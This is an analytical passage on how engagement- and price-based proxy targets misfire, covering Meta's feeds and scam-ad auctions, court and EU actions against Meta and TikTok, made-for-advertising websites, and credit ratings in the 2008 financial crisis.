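Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms after the change (0.038 SD), mostly under *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Hostility can evidently fall and time spent rise while users' experience gets worse, so a company that measured only one of the three would draw the wrong conclusion about the other two. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

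The main result, an effect on hostility, could be due to chance. The researchers had planned ten outcomes in advance, and three showed effects. The effect on hostility passes the usual 5% threshold, but one outcome in twenty would pass it by luck. However, all five rankers changed hostility in the same direction, and a ten-day experiment on X that pushed down hostile political posts had found a similar narrowing of 2.1 points. The true effect of a permanent change could well be larger, because the extension did not work on phones, mostly reworked the 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected, and gave writers no reason to adapt. No experiment on a few thousand feeds can show whether writers would become more constructive under a new target or only learn to sound constructive to a classifier.

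### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2026 a state court considered what the company owed the public for designing its feeds around engagement. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set a penalty of $375 million. On 6 August, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court held in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that the platforms were also a public nuisance. Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the platforms to a factory, the content to its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to its pollution.

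The court found that Meta's algorithms maximised engagement for all users, including teenagers. The evidence included Meta's internal tests from June 2019, which found that people who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar ones, and an internal document reporting that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The software made these recommendations without malfunctioning, because it treated a predator's clicks like any other sign of interest.

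Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, testified that Meta could choose other targets. He said the company could give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over longer periods. The court cited this testimony but did not order Meta to make any of these changes.

- Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment, to be spent over five years. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan. The court shortened it and reduced the sum because other companies share the blame.
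- Meta must never recommend a minor's account to an adult who is not already connected to it, and must keep or add other protections, including age checks and limits on chatbots.
- Users under 18 may spend at most 90 hours a month on the platforms, as ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports, and Meta must display warnings.

The judge did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations. He reasoned that the whole industry uses such features and only one company was before him. Restricting Meta alone could damage it unreasonably and, as he said of strict age checks, would probably just move users to its rivals. Because these features directly affect how content appears, he also saw a risk that restrictions would conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what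 others post. He left any restrictions to legislators and the executive.

The system still targets engagement, but the court has barred one of the worst results. Like the remedy of holding unmeasured attributes fixed, this restriction protects only what someone has listed.

The scientific basis of the ruling is open to argument. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. The court instead weighed the evidence as a whole and accepted an estimate that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The estimate is based on a 2023 survey and adjusts for other risk factors the survey recorded. It covers social media in general, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from that of bullying, lost sleep or simply having an account.

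Meta plans to appeal. It said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would fight "claims that misrepresent the facts." The safeguards apply only in New Mexico and, according to ABC News, have no deadline.

### The European case against TikTok

European regulators have targeted the ranking more directly. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok appeared to have violated the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case concerns what the feed learns from its users. In February the Commission had already criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026).

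The Commission describes an amplifying loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. If someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or sadness, the system treats this as interest and supplies more, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). A person who is struggling may watch such videos to the end without wanting a feed full of them. Milli and colleagues measured a similar gap between what users engage with and what they want, but they studied political tweets, not videos about mental health or body image.

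In its preliminary findings, the European Commission believes that TikTok did not properly assess how its algorithm can draw people into "rabbit holes" and did not do enough to prevent it. Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. Officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere.

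TikTok disputes the findings and can examine the Commission's evidence before any final decision. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

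## Advertising auctions that fund scams and sites built only to show adverts

Posts in a feed compete only on predicted engagement, but the adverts between them also compete on price. Whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram, software runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Users want to see adverts for things worth buying, and honest sellers want customers who are glad they bought, but the auction measures neither. Its proxy target combines bids with predicted clicks and leaves out whether the seller is honest.

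### How an auction picks an advert

A simple version has four steps.

1. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a response, such as a click.
2. As in a ranked feed, a model estimates how likely this user is to respond to each advert.
3. The software multiplies the bid by that probability, which gives the advert a score in dollars per showing.
4. The advert with the highest score wins, and its owner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

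Platforms add other terms to the score, such as an estimate of the advert's quality, but an example needs only these two.

Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 per click and every user has a 5% chance of clicking its advert, so the advert scores $0.10 per showing. A fake investment scheme bids $4 per click. The average user has a 1% chance of clicking its advert, so it scores $0.04 and the shop wins. But a user who has clicked on scams before has a 6% chance of clicking, so for that user the scheme scores $0.24 and wins. It pays $0.10 for the showing, the least it needs to match the shop's score.

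Both predictions are correct. The auction still picks the scam because it treats a high bid as a sign of value. This is often reasonable for honest sellers, who can only bid high if customers pay well above cost for what they get. But fraudsters can bid high without providing any value. A shop that sells $50 shoes and pays $40 to supply them can spend at most $10 on winning the sale, while a fraudster who takes $50 and sends nothing can spend nearly all of it.

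The error can then grow in two ways. First, each click on a scam raises the user's predicted response to the next one, so the people most easily fooled see the most scams. Second, the takings pay for more adverts. If the scheme bids exactly what a click is worth to it and pays $0.10 per showing, each dollar buys ten showings worth $2.40 in total. It can reinvest that money until it runs out of users like this one.

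### Meta's documents and Meta's replies

In late 2025 Engen Tham and Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described a cache of internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes reproduces the prize-winning articles. Meta's staff had themselves noted the first of the two loops, in which users who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them because the system tries to match adverts to interests.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. The table sets his replies beside the main findings.

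| What Reuters found | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. | The estimate was rough and too inclusive, because it counted many legitimate adverts. The true figure was lower, but Stone did not give it. |
| Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, worth about $7 billion a year. | User reports of scam adverts fell 58% in 18 months, and Meta removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. |
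| Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged less certain suspects more. | The higher charges made suspicious advertisers less competitive. Tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. |
| In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action costing more than 0.15% of revenue. | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. |
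| Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to. | That is not company policy. |

The $16 billion figure covers illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud, while the $7 billion figure covers only adverts with clear signs of fraud. Stone objected to the larger figure. The smaller one would still be about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Spread over 15 billion showings a day, it comes to roughly an eighth of a cent per showing, so the prices in the shoe shop example are far higher than real ones.

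A fall in user reports of scam adverts may mean that users are seeing fewer of them, or that users have given up reporting them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Those reports were about messages, not adverts, but people who get no answer to one kind of report may stop filing the other. The number of adverts removed isn't enough to show whether users are seeing fewer scams either, because it doesn't include how many adverts remained or how often each one ran.

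If the software's estimates are accurate, banning every advertiser it rates as exactly 95% likely to be a fraudster removes 19 fraudsters for each honest advertiser it blocks. A company that refuses to ban below that level is treating one wrongly blocked business as at least as bad as 19 fraudsters who keep advertising. Mistaken bans do harm honest firms, but the fraudsters' victims might weigh the two harms differently.

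According to the documents, a small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders collected more than 500. Meta's written policies also missed many scams. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The rest included offers of fake concert tickets.

The disputed limit of 0.15% works out at about $135 million over six months, and it included losses from honest adverts blocked by mistake. Another document put Meta's income from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. If the limit was binding, the team could have given up at most 4% of that sum. (Such limits on lost revenue are a more general obstacle to correcting a target.)

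Meta's own plans partly support Stone. Executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. A cut of 2.8 percentage points in one year is hard to reconcile with a strict cap of 0.15%, though growth in legitimate advertising would also lower the share. However, the last planned cut is only 0.2 points, and it would leave more than a twentieth of revenue coming from adverts that break Meta's own rules.

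### Charging suspected fraudsters more

Meta called the extra charges "penalty bids". Its software estimates the chance that an advertiser is a fraud, and likely fraudsters who fall below the threshold for removal have to pay more to win. An auction can do this by multiplying the suspect's score by a number below one. In the example, halving the scheme's score lowers it from $0.24 to $0.12, which still beats the shop's $0.10. But the scheme now needs a score of $0.20 before the penalty to match the shop, so it pays $0.20.

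Other penalties give the following results for the same user, if the shop and the scheme are the only bidders.

| Scheme's score multiplied by | Penalised score | Winner | Winner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | $0.240 | Scheme | $0.100 |
| 0.75 | $0.180 | Scheme | $0.133 |
| 0.5 | $0.120 | Scheme | $0.200 |
| 0.42 | $0.101 | Scheme | $0.238 |
| 0.4 | $0.096 | Shop | $0.096 |

A stronger penalty raises the platform's income from this user until the scheme drops out, and then income falls by more than half. The most profitable penalty is therefore just too weak to protect the user. It still slows the scheme's growth, because at $0.20 per showing, a dollar buys showings worth $1.20 to the fraudster instead of $2.40.

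Suspected scam advertisers differ in how much they can afford to pay, so any one penalty will drive some out and collect more from the rest. Reuters described the financial effect on Meta as mixed for this reason. Stone said the tests led to fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which suggests that Meta lost more from the suspects who left than it gained from surcharges on those who stayed. If so, the penalties protected some users and were not simply a way to profit from fraud. Meta still earned more from each scam advert that won, however, and penalised scams can still win the auctions for the users most likely to click on them.

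Meta applied the policy to Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the company's adverts broke its rules against deception, and began charging it more. Meta later stopped doing business with it. The address of the firm's registered headquarters did not exist, and reporters looking for it found a residential street in a mountain town.

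### Banned adverts from China

Chinese firms can advertise to people abroad on Facebook and Instagram, though Chinese citizens cannot use either platform. These firms spent $18.4 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team then cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

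By mid-2025 it was back to about 16%. A document from late 2024 says that the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and a follow-up from Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. Stone said that the team had always been temporary. He said Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it, but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. He also said Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million adverts from Chinese partners over 18 months. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said. The timing is consistent with the view that the crackdown had been working and that ending it let the adverts return, though a wave of new scams could have contributed.

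The sales system made enforcement harder. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, which earn a commission of about 10% and pass accounts on to smaller agencies. If software flags one of their adverts, the advert keeps running until a person reviews it, which may take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay was long enough for scammers to reach a huge audience.

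In May 2025 Meta staff examined 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in the previous month. More than three-quarters of the money came from accounts with these protections. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague answered that this would reduce revenue too much. The team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, but expected the advertisers to move to other accounts. Stone replied that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

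Horwitz also tested the system himself. He told three small agencies that he wanted to run banned adverts, and none refused. His adverts, which offered a return of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries, which he answered by explaining that he was a reporter. Meta's software had offered to improve the adverts with AI. It produced ten variants, one of which promised steady income from a "proven system", and suggested running them all so that it could move his money to whichever did best. Meta's tools thus automated the work of learning what the algorithm rewarded, which people had to do themselves in the Polish party's case.

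### Adverts that moved to other countries

Governments have pressed Meta to check the identity of everyone who advertises. Meta's staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking advertisers could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. The company preferred to wait until a law required it. Stone said that verification works best alongside other tools, and that verified advertisers already provided 70% of revenue.

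Taiwan made verification compulsory, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed all its profits there, and Meta complied. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation scams. Its figures cover only these kinds of scam, over a longer period in which the ministry also scanned adverts with its own AI system and set up a complaints portal.

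But many scammers advertise in several countries at once. If the software cannot show an advert in Taiwan, it spends the same budget on users elsewhere, and Meta's staff wrote that the harm would move too. A national rule protects the people it covers but can leave others worse off, much as fixing one attribute in the four-attribute feed shifts the pressure onto the rest.

In Japan, Meta also came to target the test that regulators used to judge whether it had improved. Officials looked for scams by searching Meta's public library of adverts. According to Reuters, Meta's staff worked out which words and celebrity names people searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. Stone said this was not misleading, because an advert deleted from the library also disappears from the platform. The deletions did remove those scams, but the searches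 could no longer show how many scams remained under other words. Meta later used the method in other countries.

### The courts and the European Commission

On 16 September 2026 a regional court in Frankfurt held Meta liable for scam adverts placed by third parties. The operator of a German finance website and its founder had sued because the adverts used their logo and his picture to promote investments. They reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the adverts, according to The Express Tribune's *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook* (2026).

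Meta relied on the Digital Services Act, which protects a platform that does not know about illegal content. The court rejected that defence, holding that Meta does more than make the adverts technically possible (Nicolas, 2026, *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*). Meta's automated auction decides the adverts' order and timing, which gives the company a kind of control that a purely chronological service lacks. The judges drew on a June ruling by the European Court of Justice.

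The ruling requires Meta to stop showing such adverts, pay for future damage from identical or equivalent ones, and disclose what it earned from them. Meta disagrees and can still appeal. In a similar dispute, the Court of Appeal in Warsaw sided with Rafał Brzoska, the founder of the parcel company InPost, whose likeness had appeared in fraudulent investment adverts, according to XYZ.pl's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta’s advertising model*.

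Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, objects that a platform can rank an advert without knowing what is in it. Software ranks billions of items that no employee has seen, so liability based on ranking would in effect require platforms to know about every illegal item they carry. Johnson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, also argues that such rulings do nothing to deter the fraudsters. Platforms might respond by stopping ranking, and then users would see irrelevant adverts and small businesses would waste their advertising budgets.

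The distinction between ranking and knowledge is sound, and it matters for an advert nobody has complained about. It has less force in the Frankfurt case, where the claimants had reported the adverts and identical ones kept appearing. Besides ranking adverts, Meta's software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be a fraud, and it does this before the bidding starts. A company that charges an advertiser more because of that estimate can hardly say it had no suspicion, although suspicion is not knowledge in the legal sense. A ruling based on the repeated notices and those estimates would have been narrower and easier to defend than one that applies to any platform with an algorithm.

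On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta, like TikTok, had broken the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The finding concerns Meta's duty to assess and reduce risks, not its liability for any single advert. The investigation found that millions of scam adverts had been seen billions of times in the EU. The Commission believes that Meta did not properly study tactics such as AI-made videos of public figures, did too little to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The problem stayed largely the same over Meta's first four yearly risk reports.

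The Commission's suggested remedies include verifying advertisers, sharing warnings with banks and training human reviewers. These would keep more fraudsters out of the auction but would not change how it scores those who get in.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam adverts and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta's turnover exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so under the same 6% limit that TikTok faces, its maximum fine would be at least $12 billion. Meta's staff had expected penalties of up to $1 billion and had judged that the riskiest scam adverts earned more than any settlement would cost. A fine near the maximum would cost Meta more than those adverts earned, but the Commission may impose a much smaller one or none.

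### Websites built to carry adverts

Advertisers can also lose. Large brands buy much of their online advertising through software that bids for space on thousands of websites, which is called *programmatic advertising*. A brand wants people to notice its adverts and buy its products, but sales are slow to show up and hard to trace to one advert. The software usually works toward a low price per showing and a high share of *viewable* showings. A banner usually counts as viewable if at least half of it stays on screen for one second.

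*Made-for-advertising* websites, which surround thin articles with adverts and pay other sites to send them visitors, meet both targets well. Suppose a news site charges $3.70 per thousand showings, of which 60% are viewable, and a made-for-advertising site charges $2.50, with 80% viewable. A thousand viewable showings then cost $6.17 on the news site and $3.13 on the other, so the software selects the made-for-advertising site. But if the brand makes one sale per 20,000 viewable showings on the news site and one per 100,000 on the other, it spends $123 on advertising per sale on the news site and $313 on the made-for-advertising site.

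The site's owner can reinvest much as the scammer does. If a visitor costs $0.03 to attract and sees 20 adverts at $2.50 per thousand, the owner takes in $0.05 from that visitor, before fees to middlemen. If the owner spends all of it on new visitors, the audience grows by two-thirds each round, as long as there are enough cheap visitors and willing advertisers.

The best-known estimate of the waste comes from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body. ANA (2023) collected data from 21 member companies, covering $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion advert showings between September 2022 and January 2023. Made-for-advertising sites received 15% of the money and 21% of the showings. AdExchanger reported that the same share of spending in an $88 billion world market came to about $13 billion a year.

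Those shares imply a price of about $2.50 per thousand showings on such sites and $3.70 elsewhere, so the software was finding the cheap space it had been set to find. The ANA blamed advertisers who put cost before value. AdWeek's *Only One-Third of Every Programmatic Dollar Reaches End-User, ANA Report Finds* (2023) reports that the study found no correlation between the price of advertising space and its quality, so paying more would not have solved the problem.

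The worldwide figure is rough because it extrapolates from 21 companies that may not be typical. The study began with 67 advertisers, and Digital Content Next notes that only about half had a contractual right to the data from their own buying software. Companies that could supply full records probably watched their spending more closely than most, in which case the true waste was larger.

### Why the share fell

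In the third quarter of 2025, made-for-advertising sites received 0.39% of spending in the ANA's regular benchmark, half their share in the previous quarter (ANA, 2025).

Part of that fall reflects a change in what the ANA measured. The 2023 study covered mostly banners and video on the open web. In the later benchmark, nearly 46% of spending went to adverts on internet-connected televisions, which are not made-for-advertising websites. But excluding all television spending only raises the share to about 0.7%. The companies in the benchmark also chose to join it, and an advertiser that pays for regular reports on waste is likely to reduce that waste. The figures are therefore good evidence that attentive buyers solved most of the problem, but weaker evidence about other advertisers.

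The most likely cause is a change in where companies buy advertising space. Anyone can bid for space on any participating site in an open marketplace, while a private one admits only chosen buyers and sellers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, 59% of the money in the 2023 study went through open marketplaces, which had more showings on made-for-advertising sites. ANA (2025) reported that private marketplaces handled nearly 88% of spending by the second quarter of 2025. The two trends are consistent, but nobody has run an experiment to separate the effect of this change from that of others, such as closer monitoring.

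In December 2023, ANA (2023) advised advertisers to stop spreading their money over more than 40,000 websites and buy through 75 to 100 trusted sellers. At the time, companies had put 4,500 made-for-advertising sites on lists to avoid, but few kept lists of approved sites. With an approved list, a new site earns nothing until someone has reviewed it, whereas with a list of sites to avoid, it can earn money until someone notices it.

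Buyers could make this change because they were spending their own money. They already wanted to avoid paying for useless adverts and only needed to learn that they were doing it. People cheated by scam adverts have no such control over Meta's auction because they are not its customers.

Advertisers still waste a lot of money in other ways. The share of spending that reached viewable, fraud-free showings outside made-for-advertising sites rose from 36% in 2023 to 41% in early 2025. HispanicAd's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* attributes the rise largely to the decline of such sites. The share reached a record 45.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fiducia (2026), a partner in the benchmark. That quarter, 27.2% of the money went to transaction costs and 10.1% to adverts that nobody could see. This share is a better proxy than price, but it also doesn't measure whether the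 adverts persuaded anyone.

### Sites written by machines

Operators of made-for-advertising sites used to pay writers or copy text. By 2026, a language model could write a passable article for almost nothing. In the earlier example, where each visitor brings a profit of $0.02, an article that costs $20 needs 1,000 visitors to pay for itself, while an article that costs $0.02 needs only one visitor. An operator can therefore cover subjects with tiny audiences, run many sites at once and replace a blocked site within a day.

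Software that produces text cheaply makes new sites easier to create, which weakens lists of sites to avoid much more than lists of approved ones. A buyer who deals only with approved sellers never bids on the new sites, however many appear. That may be why the measured share of spending on made-for-advertising sites kept falling through 2025, even as writing software became cheaper and better.

The share could also be low because some of these sites no longer look the way buyers expect. Buyers usually recognise them by their crowded pages and paid-for visitors, but text of reasonable quality lets an operator earn money with fewer adverts and with visitors from search engines. Such a site could escape the label and still be no more useful to its readers. How much advertisers spend on machine-written sites in 2026 is uncertain, but the money most likely comes from those who check least. In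 the first quarter of the year, the benchmark's stronger group of advertisers turned 54.0% of its spending into showings of acceptable quality and the weaker group only 32.1%, the widest gap the ANA had recorded.

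## Investment capital steered by credit ratings

Large investors, like large advertisers, often buy according to a score that someone else calculates. A *credit rating* is a letter grade for debt, from AAA at the top to D for default. The best-known rating agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Investors want their money back, even in a recession, and enough interest to make up for the risk. The grade covers only part of this, either the chance of default or the average expected loss. It is still a useful proxy target for a pension fund that can't study thousands of borrowers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, ratings steered far more capital than they could have as advice alone, because laws and contracts also relied on them.

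### One grade in many rules

Banks must fund part of what they own with shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under a 2001 US rule, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of securities backed by such loans and rated AAA or AA. With $16 million of capital, it could hold $400 million of the loans or $1 billion of the securities.

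Many funds also promised clients that they would buy only debt above a certain grade. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that some banks, insurers, pension funds and others were legally required to hold AAA or *investment-grade* assets (BBB− or better). This pressured the agencies to inflate their grades.

Each rule was reasonable by itself, since a rule about safe assets needs some test of safety. Together, the rules made the effects of any rating mistake much more widespread. When investors judge a security separately, their errors partly cancel out, but when they must all follow the same grade, one faulty formula moves all their money in the same direction, and a later downgrade gives them all a reason to sell at once.

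Assigning the grades also required great precision. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's historical figures for corporate bonds, in which AAA bonds defaulted at a rate of 0.02% a year and BBB− bonds at 0.75%. Ten grades fit into that narrow range. An agency watching 1,000 AAA bonds should expect about one default in five years, so it could grade too generously for a long time before defaults revealed the error.

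### Two bonds that default 10% of the time

Few companies are safe enough to earn an AAA rating, but banks made AAA securities out of risky loans. They pooled many loans and sold claims on the pool, called *tranches*, which take losses in a fixed order. Such a security is called a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO).

Coval and colleagues explain it with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of default. The pool issues two claims of $1 each. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and the junior claim fails with probability 19%. If the bonds always default together, pooling achieves nothing and both claims fail 10% of the time. In between,

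chance that the senior claim fails = 1% + 9% × correlation

where the correlation runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together).

| Correlation of defaults | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The two chances always add up to 20%, because tranching moves risk from one investor to another without removing any. The senior claim's grade therefore depends on the correlation, which agencies could ignore when they rated one company at a time.

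Pooling more bonds creates more safe claims. With three independent bonds and three claims, the claims have a 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% chance of failing, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than any of the bonds. Banks could also repeat the process with the leftover claims. If a bank pools the junior claim that has a 19% chance of failing with an identical one from another pair of bonds, the senior claim on the new pool has only a 3.6% chance of failing. This is a CDO made from CDOs, or *CDO-squared*.

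Repeated pooling and slicing magnifies small errors in estimated default risk. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. The middle tranche of each pool earned a BBB−. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and sliced them again, and the new middle tranche earned an AAA. If the bonds' true chance of default was 7.5%, their ratings barely fell, but the AAA tranche dropped to BBB−. At 10%, that tranche lost half its expected payoff, while the senior tranches of the original 40 pools lost only 0.01%.

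Even a perfectly accurate rating would not have measured when in the business cycle losses were likely to occur. A large pool spreads out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so its senior tranches fail mainly when the whole economy is in trouble. A bond that fails only after a hurricane can have the same chance of default and the same grade, although its losses are unrelated to the business cycle. Coval and colleagues found that investors in senior tranches received far too little extra interest for the risk of losses in a downturn.

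### Deals built to meet the grade

Agencies rated these deals largely with software, and they let the arrangers who designed the deals use it too. S&P gave arrangers its CDO Evaluator free of charge, as Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) report in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*. An arranger could change the mix of loans or the size of a tranche and see how much AAA debt the model would allow before anyone at the agency reviewed the deal.

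Benmelech and Dlugosz collected data on 3,912 tranches of CDOs backed by company loans. By value, 71% of the securities were rated AAA, although 85% of the loan pools had an average rating of B, well below investment grade. Four standard structures accounted for 63% of the deals. They suspect that arrangers followed a template that produced the highest ratings at the lowest cost.

One of those deals, the $300 million Octagon Investment Partners V, sold 79% of its value as AAA debt even though its pool of loans had an expected default rate of 14%. This gap between the grade of the loans and the grade of the tranches is not in itself evidence of error, because lenders usually recover part of a defaulted loan and the other 21% of the deal would take the first losses. As of 2009, CDOs backed by company loans had also fared much better than those backed by mortgage securities.

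Ratings can end up too high when arrangers choose loans whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose the model gives two kinds of loan a 10% chance of default, but one kind actually has a 15% chance and pays more interest. An arranger who only has to meet the model's standard will choose the riskier kind. In the two-bond example, if defaults are independent, the senior claim then fails 2.25% of the time, while the model's estimate stays at 1%. Lenders learn which loans sell and make more of them, as publishers did with posts that ranked well on Facebook.

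Agency staff also overrode the rating models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model implied. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments, and those with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

Researchers disagree about how competition between agencies contributed. In *rating shopping*, an issuer consults several agencies and uses the most generous rating. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found some support for this, since tranches rated by a single agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, but more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P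 defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. That points toward *catering*, in which agencies relax their own standards to win business. Both findings could be right, since the first concerns early downgrades and the second concerns defaults.

### From top grades to more loans

The AAA part of a mortgage pool was easy to sell, but the lower-rated tranches could be hard to sell. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, CDOs changed that by becoming buyers of these riskier tranches. The loop then had four steps.

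1. Lenders made *subprime* loans, to borrowers with poor credit records, and sold them to Wall Street.
2. Banks sliced pools of these loans into mortgage securities and sold the AAA tranches to investors bound by ratings.
3. CDOs bought the lower tranches and turned most of their value into new AAA securities.
4. The money from these sales paid for more loans.

Coval and colleagues collected figures that fit this account. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22% of new mortgages. Over the same decade, borrowers took on more debt relative to the value of their homes, and lenders approved more loans with little or no documentation. CDOs that held other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the market in 1998 to 55% in 2006. By mid-2007, 37,000 structured securities in the United States had the top rating. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006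 revenue from rating structured products, more than it earned from rating corporate bonds.

The models had little data on how subprime loans would perform in a downturn, because large-scale subprime lending was new and the economy had been growing. When house prices fell, the loans defaulted together. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities, which many CDOs were built from, fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

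The Commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", but four members dissented, as Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

### House prices as a rival explanation

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that borrowers and investors made sensible decisions given what they believed about house prices, but that those beliefs were wrong. They reject the explanation that financial insiders deceived both groups. If prices keep rising, a borrower who can't pay can sell the house or refinance, so even a careless loan is fairly safe. Wall Street banks' losses support this view, since a bank that knew its products were bad would have had good reason not to keep so many of them.

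*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) challenges the role of ratings more directly. It covers mortgage securities issued without a government guarantee, a market that totaled about $5.8 trillion between 1987 and 2013, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. By 2013, the AAA securities had lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones among them had done particularly well. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that agencies had misrated AAA mortgage securities only modestly.

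A loss of 2.3% is small compared with the panic, but large for an AAA security. If investors recover half of a defaulted bond's value, Fitch's historical figures imply ten-year losses of about 0.1% on AAA corporate bonds and 1.9% on BBB bonds. By this rough comparison, AAA mortgage securities performed slightly worse than BBB corporate bonds, but they did so during an exceptional housing slump. Results from a single slump can't establish the average loss over many decades.

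Coval and colleagues' simulation would also predict the small losses on AAA mortgage securities. In their model, top tranches made directly from loans survive large errors, while top tranches made from other tranches do not. Ospina and Uhlig's results therefore count against the claim that ratings were badly wrong everywhere, but ratings could still have been badly wrong on repackaged mortgage debt.

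Mistaken beliefs about house prices can't explain all of the agencies' behaviour. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of one agency. The departments had different financial incentives but presumably much the same information about house prices. The one that rated new deals used more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing deals. Neither changes in the loan pools nor the time between the two departments' reports explained the gap.

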